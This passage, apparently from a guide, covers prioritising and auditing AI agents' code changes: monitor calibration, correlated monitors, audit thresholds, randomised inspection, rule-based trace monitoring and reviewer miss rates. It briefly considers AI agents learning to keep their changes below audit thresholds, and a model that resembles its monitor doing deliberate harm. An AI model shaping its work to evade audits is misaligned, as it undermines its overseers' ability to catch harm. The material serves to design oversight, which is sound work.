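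*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) measures a signal by how much it improves the best achievable decision beyond the information already available. In the original example, location adds 17 percentage points to the expected harm that the score alone catches. By the same standard, any of these corrections is worth keeping if it raises the expected harm caught on labelled changes that the team didn't use to fit it.

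### False correlation in audit labels

Estimating each tier's ratios from auditors' verdicts can make the two signals look correlated when they aren't. In the original example, the monitor behaves identically in all three tiers. The table shows the true share of changes with high scores alongside the share a team would see if it looked only at the 200 changes it audited.

| Tier | Harmful, all changes | Harmful, audited | Harmless, all changes | Harmless, audited |
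|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 67% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 1% | 34% |
| C | 60% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

Auditors opened medium-scoring changes in tier A but none in tier C. As a result, a third of the harmful changes they found in tier A had only medium scores, which makes harm there appear subtler than in tier C. The likelihood ratios calculated from the audited changes are also wrong. The ratio for a high score is 6.7 in tier A (67% ÷ 10%) and 1 in tier C, when the true value is 60 in both. If the team used these ratios for next month's queue, it would treat high scores in tier C as no evidence of harm.

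Medical researchers call this partial verification. Fanshawe and colleagues describe studies in which only people who test positive on at least one of two tests get a definitive examination. Two of the eight combinations of test results and true status then never appear in the data, so researchers have to make assumptions about them. Random audits make most of those assumptions unnecessary.

### Risk matrices and negative correlation

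Many organisations combine likelihood and severity with a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority such as low, medium or high to each pair of ratings. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more serious hazards tend to be less frequent. Even without that correlation, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

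*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one of an ounce five times an hour and the other of ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, and the ten-pound leak would get the higher priority, even though the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how a risk matrix can do worse than chance. Cox assumed that frequency equals a constant minus severity and used a grid with two levels of each. If the constant is 0.75 and the line between low and high is 0.5, a hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both ratings are low, so the matrix gives it low priority, although its risk is 0.14 (0.4 × 0.35). A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65 and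 gets medium priority, although its risk is only 0.065. With these numbers, every medium-priority hazard is a smaller risk than every low-priority one, so anyone using the matrix to choose between the two would always pick the smaller risk, whereas a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data in which frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The matrix ranked the larger risks above the smaller ones, and the kind of error Cox described appeared only after they added artificial data points. Their logarithmic scales probably helped, because adding levels approximates multiplying the underlying numbers. The lowest priority level still included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

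They also expect negative correlation to be common, because people work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards. Code may follow the same pattern if sensitive files have the strictest tests. Unlike a coarse grid, multiplying a calibrated probability by a harm weight still works in this case, because it gives each change its own value however the two numbers are related across the queue.

The difference shows up even without correlation. According to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix satisfies three consistency rules that Cox proposed. The cell where both ratings are highest is red, every cell where either rating is lowest is green, and the rest are yellow. In the example week, that makes five changes red and 297 yellow. A team that audits the red changes and a random 195 of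 the yellow ones catches 67% of the expected harm, compared with 80% for the full ranking. The team reads none of the 74 high-scoring changes in tier C, because they are green.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Double counting can also occur between two monitors. Suppose each gives high scores to 60% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones. If their scores are independent within each group, two high scores have a likelihood ratio of 60 × 60 = 3,600. But if the second monitor also gives high scores to 80% of the harmful changes that the first scores high, and to half of the harmless ones, the ratio is only 96 (0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5)). A team that multiplied the two monitors' separate ratios would rank a tier C change with two high scores far above a medium-scoring tier A change, which has a value of 333, when it should rank below it. To avoid this, the team can treat each pair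 of scores as a single result and count how often it occurs among harmful and harmless changes.

Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, note that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other. The dependence affects recall as well. If a team flags a change when either monitor does, and their recalls are *r*₁ and *r*₂, then:

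combined recall = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂ − *ρ* × √(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)*r*₂(1 − *r*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two monitors' flags among harmful changes. Two monitors with 60% recall catch 84% together if *ρ* is 0, 72% if it is 0.5, and 60% if it is 1. A negative correlation would raise the combined recall above 84%. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of a PCR test and an antibody test for COVID-19, which can disagree about an infected person because they detect different stages of the infection. Two monitors might complement each other similarly if one reads only the code and the other reads the agent's session.

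Repeating the same test usually adds much less. Fanshawe and colleagues examined a stool test for bowel cancer that detected nine of ten cancers. A repeat test missed the same cancer, so recall stayed at 90% instead of rising to the 99% expected if the tests were independent. The correlation between the two tests was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the rest, who had fewer false alarms than independence would predict. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to treat a second run of the same monitor as independent evidence.

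Advani compared a small classifier, which learned which words and phrases tend to accompany false success, with the best of many configurations of a language model acting as a judge. When each flagged 10% of cases, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. The judges were 2024 and 2025 models, and they tended to accept the claims of agents that sounded confident.

The published precision figures imply that these two results come from different mixes of cases. About 7% of the classifier's cases were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. In the judge's mix, even a perfect detector that flagged 10% of cases could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. By a rough conversion, the judge would catch about 15% of them in the classifier's mix, so the difference in mix does not explain the whole gap.

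The two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.41, and each caught some false successes that the other missed. Combining them raised the chance of ranking a false success above a genuine one only from 83.4% to 85.5%. The gain was probably small mainly because the judge was weak. A judge that inaccurate would add only one or two percentage points even if its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. The 0.41 covers the whole test set, so a team couldn't use it as *ρ* in the formula above, which uses the correlation among harmful cases alone.

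Accurate models can have the opposite problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and measured how often the models were wrong on the same questions. Their main group had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and an average error correlation of 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

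effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference, since they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

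Pairs of one leading and one open-weight model had an error correlation of only 0.07. This is weak evidence for pairing a strong monitor with an older or weaker one, because the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time when choosing between two answers. Many of their errors were probably close to random, and random errors don't correlate with another model's errors. A majority vote of six leading models and five weaker ones was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, below the 93.3% for three leading models on their own. On a second dataset, where the leading models did much worse, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A weaker monitor is therefore most likely to help where the strong one struggles, and a team has to check whether that applies using its own labelled changes.

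An average correlation can also hide the errors that matter most. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with a shared bias was wrong together on up to 20% of questions. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, making the judges look more independent even though their majority decisions became less reliable. A team with two monitors should therefore count the harmful changes that both miss, separately for each tier. Out of 200 labelled harmful changes, two independent monitors with 60% recall each would both miss about 32. If the team's monitors have the same recall but both miss 56, the correlation among harmful changes is 0.5, and reading those 56 may show what kind of harm neither monitor detects.

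## Setting thresholds for a fixed number of audits

In the example week, auditors work down the ranking and stop after 200 changes. The last is a medium-scoring change in tier B, with a 0.33% probability of harm and a weight of 10, so auditing it prevents about 0.033 units of expected harm. That value is the cut-off for the whole queue, and it determines how suspicious a change in each tier has to be to get audited.

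### From one cut-off to a threshold for each tier

A change warrants an audit if its probability of harm is at least the cut-off divided by its tier's harm weight. With a cut-off of 0.033, this minimum probability is about 0.03% in tier A, 0.3% in tier B and 3% in tier C.

Banks can set thresholds for suspicious transfers in the same way. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues show in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) that a bank that wants to minimise its losses should investigate a transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of investigating divided by the amount transferred. If an investigation costs €10, the threshold for a €1,000 transfer is 1%. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

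The bank's rule doesn't limit the number of investigations. If a code team audited every change where an audit would prevent at least 0.01 units of harm, even low-scoring changes in tier A would qualify, and the team would need to do 826 audits that week. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) describes this conflict between a cost-based threshold and a fixed budget. When the budget is fixed, doing one audit means giving up another, and economists call the value of the best audit given up the shadow price. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best way to assign tasks to people and models with limited capacity is to subtract a fixed shadow price for each person or model from its expected performance on the task, then pick the one with the highest result. In the example,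 the shadow price of an audit is 0.033 units of harm.

A different budget moves all three thresholds together:

| Audits | Expected harm caught | Value of the last audit | Minimum probability in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 0.33 | 0.33% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 100 | 75% | 0.057 | 0.057% | 0.57% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.033 | 0.033% | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| 400 | 88% | 0.011 | 0.011% | 0.11% | 1.1% |

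The first 50 audits catch more of the expected harm than the next 350 combined. Doubling the number of audits from 200 to 400 raises the share caught by less than eight percentage points, and a better monitor could raise it more. If 80% of harmful changes got high scores instead of 60%, and the shares getting medium and low scores were halved, 200 audits would catch 90% of the expected harm.

### Fixed thresholds and percentiles

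Once a team has chosen its thresholds, it could keep them fixed. For example, it could audit every high-scoring change, plus every medium-scoring change in tier A, which takes 151 audits in the example week. But the workload could then grow even if the code were no more dangerous. If a new version of the monitor gave high scores to 2% of harmless changes instead of 1%, the same rule would require 246 audits.

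A percentile threshold, which Meta uses for its risk score, avoids this. Auditing the top 2% of changes by expected harm takes 200 audits for every 10,000 changes, however the monitor's scores shift. But the expected harm needed to trigger an audit now varies, so a change that would be audited one week may go unread in a week when many others are worse. A percentile also fixes only the share of changes audited, so if 20,000 changes arrive, the top 2% is 400 audits.

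Each week, a team with a fixed staff can audit the 200 top-ranked changes and record the value of auditing the lowest-ranked of them. If that value jumps from 0.033 to 0.3, either the monitor has changed or the code has become more dangerous, and the team should find out which.

Changes arrive one at a time, though, and a team may not want to wait until Friday to rank them. Wu and colleagues use a running counter to keep each person's or model's workload near its target. A simple version for audits adds 1 to the counter for each audit and subtracts 0.02 for each change that arrives, but never lets the counter fall below zero. The cut-off is the counter multiplied by a small constant. With a constant of 0.001, a counter of 33 gives the cut-off of 0.033. If 50 changes above the cut-off arrive close together, auditing them raises the cut-off to about 0.08, which excludes everything in tier C.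 The cut-off then falls by 0.02 for every thousand changes that arrive without an audit.

### Ties, long audits and surges

The 200 audits cover only 49 of about 226 medium-scoring changes in tier B. If finer scores can't separate these, the team should choose among them at random, because auditing them in order of arrival would leave no audits for changes that arrive later in the week.

When audits differ in length, the cut-off should be set in harm prevented per hour. If the 200 audits in the example take an hour each, the cut-off is 0.033 units per hour. At that cut-off, an audit should take at most 1.7 hours for a high-scoring change in tier C, 10 hours for a medium-scoring change in tier A, and 17 hours for a high-scoring change in tier B.

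Surges are harder to plan for. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) points out that earlier schemes for prioritising security alerts fixed the order before anyone knew how many alerts would arrive. The number can vary widely. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) analysed hospital data in which alerts about employees opening their neighbours' records averaged 114 a day, with a standard deviation of 80.

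If 20,000 changes arrive in a week instead of 10,000, with the same mix of tiers and scores, the share of expected harm that 200 audits catch falls from 80% to 75%, and the expected harm that gets through more than doubles, from 16 units to 41. The team can borrow auditors for the week or slow down the agents doing its least urgent work.

A surge may also affect only one kind of change. Yan and colleagues cap the share of the budget that each type of alert can use, so a burst of false alarms in one type doesn't use up every audit. The cap would also limit audits during a burst of real harm, so when a tier reaches its cap, someone should read a few of its remaining changes before deciding to skip the rest.

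### Holding a change or merging it first

A change can wait for its audit, or it can merge at once and be reverted if the auditor finds a problem. Waiting makes sense when the expected harm before the audit is greater than the harm the delay would cause.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a case where damage grows in proportion to how long a violation goes undetected. If a harmful change did its damage evenly over ten days, merging it two days before its audit would allow a fifth of the harm. The expected loss is 0.11 units for a high-scoring change in tier B, more than three times the value of the last audit in the queue, and under 0.01 units for a medium-scoring one. Some damage happens all at once, as when a change leaks a key, and an audit after merging prevents almost none of it. The ranking should therefore count only the harm that an audit could still prevent.

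A threshold can also account for the harm done by delay. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. Their rule is based on the probability of fraud, the price of the order, and the profit and goodwill lost when an investigation is needless. They reject a threshold on probability times price alone, because it would send almost every expensive order to investigators and hold up honest customers. With a profit margin of 10%, a simplified version of their rule sends an order to investigators only if the probability of fraud is above 10%, whatever the price.

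That floor would be far too high for code, where the harm can far outweigh a delay, but the objection still applies. Urgent security fixes often land in tier A, and holding every change there would delay them. Holding only those above the cut-off delays about 50 of the 500. The team should also set a maximum wait, after which a named person decides whether the change can merge.

### Auditing every top-tier change

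Some teams would rather have a person read every top-tier change, whatever its score. In the example, that would take 500 audits, but the team can do only 200. If auditors divided the same hours among all 500, each change would get 24 minutes instead of an hour. Even if they missed nothing at that speed, they would catch 61% of the expected harm, compared with 80% for the ranking.

The argument for the rule is that it doesn't rely on the monitor. The table is for a team that can do 500 full audits. Its last column shows what happens when the monitor has failed, meaning harmful changes get the same mix of scores as harmless ones.

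| How the team uses 500 audits | Harm caught if the monitor works | Harm caught if its scores are uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Every change in tier A | 61% | 61% |
| One ranking by expected harm | 89% | 25% |

Auditing all of tier A is better only if the chance that the monitor has failed is above about 44%. A chance that high is implausible for accidents, because such a complete failure would show up on labelled changes. It is harder to rule out for deliberate harm by a model that resembles the monitor.

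The rule works best for a small set of code. Suppose the team reserves it for the monitor, the permission system and a few similar components, which together receive 60 of tier A's 500 changes. The ranking would already have selected about six of those. Auditing the other 54 means dropping the 54 lowest-ranked audits elsewhere, which reduces the expected harm caught by only 1.6 percentage points. The rule protects this code regardless of the monitor's scores, and its verdicts are free of the bias that comes from auditing only suspicious changes. The set has to stay small enough for auditors to read every change to it properly.

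### Why predictable audits invite adaptation

If people know exactly where a threshold lies, some will stay just below it. Spain's tax agency watches companies more closely once their reported revenue passes €6 million, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that companies cluster just under that line. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, estimates that these companies reduced their reported revenue by an average of €101,000, or 1.7%. Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to gather just below Amazon's cut-off, so they give extra weight to confirmed cases near it when they update their model.

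Developers and AI agents can adapt to the audit rules without bad intent, though accidents don't adapt. If audited changes merge two days later than others, developers have a reason to keep their work out of the top tier, and a company that rewards its agents for fast merges may train them to do the same.

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector who can't check everything and someone who may gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. If the fare is *f* and the fine is *b*, the inspector should check passengers with probability *f* ÷ *b*. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is 5%. At that rate, a passenger who never buys a ticket pays as much on average as one who always does. This only works if the checks are unpredictable. Avenhaus suggests that Munich's inspections cost more than they brought in partly because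 habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors.

Yan and colleagues used the hospital data and credit card applications to compare ways of ordering audits. Auditing the types of alert with the worst consequences first tended to do very poorly, because a violator could predict which types the auditors would never reach. Their method varied the order at random and capped the budget for each type. On the hospital data, it deterred every simulated violator with about 90 audits a day, under a quarter of the average number of alerts. The simulation used invented penalties and assumed that violators knew the policy and responded perfectly to it. Real employees might not, so predictable rules might work better against them than these results suggest.

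A team can publish its audit method, including each tier's chance of an audit, and keep only the individual draws unpredictable. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, argue that an audit policy should work even when everyone knows it, as a good encryption method does. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call it leadership when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

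Announcing exactly where audits will happen can sometimes work better than keeping it secret. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that when there are few police, telling drivers where the police are at least prevents speeding on those roads, but that with many police or high fines, secrecy makes people obey the law everywhere. This supports openly auditing every change to a small set of critical code and choosing some of the remaining audits at random.

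A team should also spread its random audits over the week, because everyone can see when they have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods. With one inspection for ten periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should use it in the first period with probability 1 in 11. If it is still unused, the probability becomes 1 in 10 for the second period, and so on. Committing to this schedule gives the inspectee a reason to obey for as long as the inspection remains unused.

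These models assume that the party being inspected cares about a penalty. An AI agent may not, so random audits may deter agents less than they deter fare dodgers. Random audits still give every change some chance of being audited, even when its tier and score are both low.

### How many audits to choose at random

Choosing 20 of the 200 audits at random lowers the share of expected harm caught by 0.8 percentage points. The loss is small because the random audits replace the 20 lowest-ranked ones, which would each prevent only 0.033 units of harm.

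*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a simulation that selected 600 US tax returns a year from returns the IRS had audited at random. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million in total. Choosing a small share of the 600 at random found $41.3 million, a difference within the margin of error, while choosing all of them at random found $12.7 million. The small random share also cut the error in the estimate of average underpayment from 16.4% to 6.1%.

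The random share of audits should stay small, because targeting is usually much better. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimates that targeted pollution inspections in India reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have, even though the regulator choosing the targets had poor information.

Twenty random audits among 9,820 otherwise unread changes give each change about a 0.2% chance of being audited. By the logic of the ticket example, that chance would deter a violator only if the penalty were about 500 times the gain. It makes sense to concentrate the random audits where harm would be worst. If 12 of the 20 go to the 450 otherwise unread changes in tier A, each of those changes has a 2.7% chance. The team should record every change's chance of selection, because it will need these probabilities to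 estimate how much harm the queue misses.

### Using rules to choose what a model reads

Computing time can be as limited as auditors' time, especially when a model reads agents' full sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of monitoring one session:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × scores averaged × tokens written per score

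A token is a short piece of text, about a word or less. Prices differ roughly tenfold between models. If the provider can return several answers to one prompt, averaging five scores multiplies only the output cost. Some providers can't do this. A monitor that rereads the session before each action can also read the same early steps many times.

Simple rules can reduce the number of actions the model has to read. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) tests this with rules that look for risky types or sequences of actions, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 examines the action and the agent's recent history before the action takes effect. The system flags a session after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones.

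The researchers started with a single broad rule and had the same model revise the rules and the audit instructions over five rounds. They kept a revision only if it improved a score that rewarded detections and penalised false alarms and token use. They then tested the system on 149 recorded sessions of office work, 81 of them unsafe, from tasks they hadn't used for tuning:

| Method | Unsafe sessions detected | Safe sessions flagged | Model audits per session | Tokens per session |
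|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules lowered detection by about nine percentage points and used 69% fewer tokens than reading every action. With an average budget of 14,600 tokens per session, a team could read every action in about 31% of its sessions and detect 25% of all unsafe sessions, or use the tuned rules on every session and detect 73%.

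The model detected ten unsafe sessions only when it read everything. In five of them, no rule matched the action that mattered. In the other five, the model examined the relevant actions but judged them too mildly to flag the session. Better rules would have fixed at most half of these misses.

The model's provider sometimes refused to process a session because it contained harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal. Without those 14, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%, since the audit stopped at the refusal and might otherwise have caught some of those sessions. Sending refused sessions to a person is sensible, but the refusals may disappear if a team switches models.

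Tuned rules may also perform worse on new kinds of work. Detection reached 95% on the sessions used for tuning, 22 points higher than on the test. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of safe sessions.

The tuned rules' effect on false alarms matters most when auditors have to review the model's flags. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 sessions would produce about 1,190 flags if the model read every action and about 600 with the tuned rules. A team that could audit only 200 flagged sessions, chosen at random, would find on average 1.4 harmful ones in the first case and 2.4 in the second, even though the tuned rules detect fewer overall. But the false-positive rates come from only eight and four flagged sessions out of 68, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

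## Testing whether the queue catches harmful changes

The example week assumes that auditors notice every harmful change they read. If they notice only half, the changes they read still carry 80% of the expected harm, but the auditors stop only 40% of it. A team therefore has to test its auditors as well as its ranking.

### How often people block a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how people decide whether to let a coding agent run a command, which is a quicker decision than an audit. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

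Testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reads commands and blocks risky ones, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those four numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
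|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both caught 937 − 800 = 137 commands. Adding the 6 that only testers caught gives 143, which matches the published total. Neither caught the remaining 110.

The testers added very little to the classifier because they caught only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the classifier and the testers blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%.

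Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code.

The study is mainly a reason not to replace audits with an approval button. Its 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often an auditor would notice a harmful change. Approving a command takes a second or two and interrupts other work, and the person sees only a short piece of text. An auditor has set aside time to look for harm and reads the whole change with its task and tests. Figures from ordinary use also suggest that people look harder at some requests than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those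 rejections probably reflect a preference for another design, so they don't show that people are good at spotting harm in plans.

### What reviewers find when they look for harm

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment closer to an audit. In it, 150 developers reviewed a change with two planted vulnerabilities: an error message that exposed sensitive data and an outdated algorithm for protecting passwords. Of the developers who got no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of those asked to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% the second. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, made no significant difference.

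Telling people to look for harm therefore makes a large difference, which is a good reason to keep audits separate from ordinary review. But about half of the developers who were looking still missed each flaw, even though both flaws were well-known types. Several who missed the password flaw said they hadn't known the algorithm was unsafe, so it also matters who audits which code. Until a team has measured how often its own auditors notice a problem, 50% is a more sensible guess than 100%.

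Giving auditors the monitor's reasons may not raise that figure. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted defects. They found a median of 50% of the defects, with or without a review written by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the defects on average, so developers who had one found few others. These developers mostly commented on lines mentioned in GPT-4's review. Across 24 reviews in each condition, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review.

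GPT-4 is an old model, and a better monitor would point to more of the real problems. The narrowing of attention could still matter when the monitor's reasons are vague about the harm or point to the wrong place. An auditor can avoid this by reading the change and writing down any concerns before opening the monitor's reasons.

### Why people miss rare harm

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

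In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that no target was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests the true effect is somewhat smaller than the average.

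In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of cases contained a target. The example queue is in that range, with about 6.3 harmful changes among the 200 audited, or 3%. If only one change in 100,000 were harmful, about 0.03% of audited changes would be harmful, and auditors could work for months without finding one. Reading code for an hour differs from glancing at a picture of a suitcase, so the exact miss rates don't apply to audits, but the tendency to miss rare targets probably does.

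Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) report a field experiment in which people looked for abnormal cells on a medical labelling platform. They recommend putting more positive cases among the known examples that give people feedback, and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Asking for probabilities may help code auditors too. If an auditor writes "10% likely to be harmful" instead of simply approving a change, a second person can follow up the doubt.

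### How reviewers treat AI-written changes over time

Reviewers of AI-written code seem to become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset compiled by Li and colleagues to study 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

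The agents may also have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't establish the cause. But they found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on commenting, which looks more like declining effort than well-founded trust. They suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

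Reviewers described a stricter standard in the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Of the 239 respondents, 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The survey asked whether they would accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the changes had passed automated tests. For refactoring, which tidies code without altering what it does, 52.3% would accept a human's change and 19.7% an AI's, the largest gap of the eight. Few would accept changes to authentication and security code from either (8.4% for human-written changes and 5.4% for AI-written ones). The survey always asked about human authors first and worded the second question slightly differently, so these gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship.

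These answers describe intentions, and nobody checked whether stricter reviewers caught more harmful changes. Some of the reported habits would help mainly with careless work. For example, 64.9% of respondents said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if its description was vague, but a deliberately harmful change is unlikely to have a vague description.

### Why measured recall comes out too high

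A team can count the harmful changes its auditors find, but it doesn't know whether the changes they don't audit are harmful. If nearly all audits go to highly ranked changes, nearly all the known harmful changes will be highly ranked, and the ranking will look excellent no matter how many harmful changes it ranks low.

Suppose a team audits the 100 highest-ranked of 1,000 changes, plus a random 90 of the other 900. It finds eight harmful changes in the first group and one in the random sample. Each of the other 900 changes had a 1 in 10 chance of being audited, so the one harmful change found there represents about ten. The ranking's estimated recall is therefore 8 out of 18, or about 44%. Counting only the nine harmful changes the team found would give 89%.

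| Group | Changes | Audited | Chance of an audit | Harmful changes found | Weight | Estimated harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 100 | 100 | 100% | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| The rest | 900 | 90 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The corrected recall is 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. The method is called *inverse-probability weighting*, because each harmful change counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

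estimated harmful changes = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the harmful changes found

To estimate the share of expected harm caught, the team also multiplies each term by the tier's harm weight. If auditors miss half the harm in both groups, the estimated total harm will be too low, but the recall estimate will still be about right. The recall estimate becomes unreliable if auditors skim the random picks because they expect to find nothing, so auditors shouldn't know which changes were drawn at random.

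Partial verification has the same effect in medical studies. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal results, 75 have a biopsy and 50 are ill. Of the 400 with normal results, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are ill. Recall among people with biopsies is 91% (50 ÷ 55), but it falls to 57% when the biopsy results are weighted to represent all 500 people.

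The error can be large in practice. *proxymate* (2026) describes a messaging platform where most of the accounts that experts labelled came from a review queue. Of the labelled accounts, 31.9% were scams, but weighting them to represent the whole platform lowered the estimated scam rate to 3.0%.

### What random audits can't show

The correction removes the bias, but its result depends on the few harmful changes that random audits happen to find. In the medical example, the corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans found two ill people, 87% if they found one, and 100% if they found none. Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when so few cases are missed.

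The problem is worse for code audits, because harm is much rarer. In the example week, if 180 audits follow the ranking and 20 are random, about 3.8 (0.04%) of the 9,820 changes that the ranking doesn't select are harmful. At 20 a week, a team does 1,040 random audits a year and should expect to find about 0.4 harmful changes, so it will find none in about two years out of three.

Finding no harmful changes for a year only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,040). At that limit, the ranking would miss 28 harmful changes a week and select only about 18% of the total.

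| Harmful changes found by random audits in a year | Estimated recall of the ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% |

None of these results is close to the true figure of 62%. To find ten harmful changes, enough for a rough estimate, the team would need about 26,000 random audits, or 25 years' worth.

Giving suspicious changes a higher chance of selection helps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses this approach to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Each day's sample favours items with many views and high risk scores from a model. Every item has some chance of selection, and the estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. The model's score affects which items Pinterest examines,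 but Pinterest doesn't use it to decide whether they break the rules.

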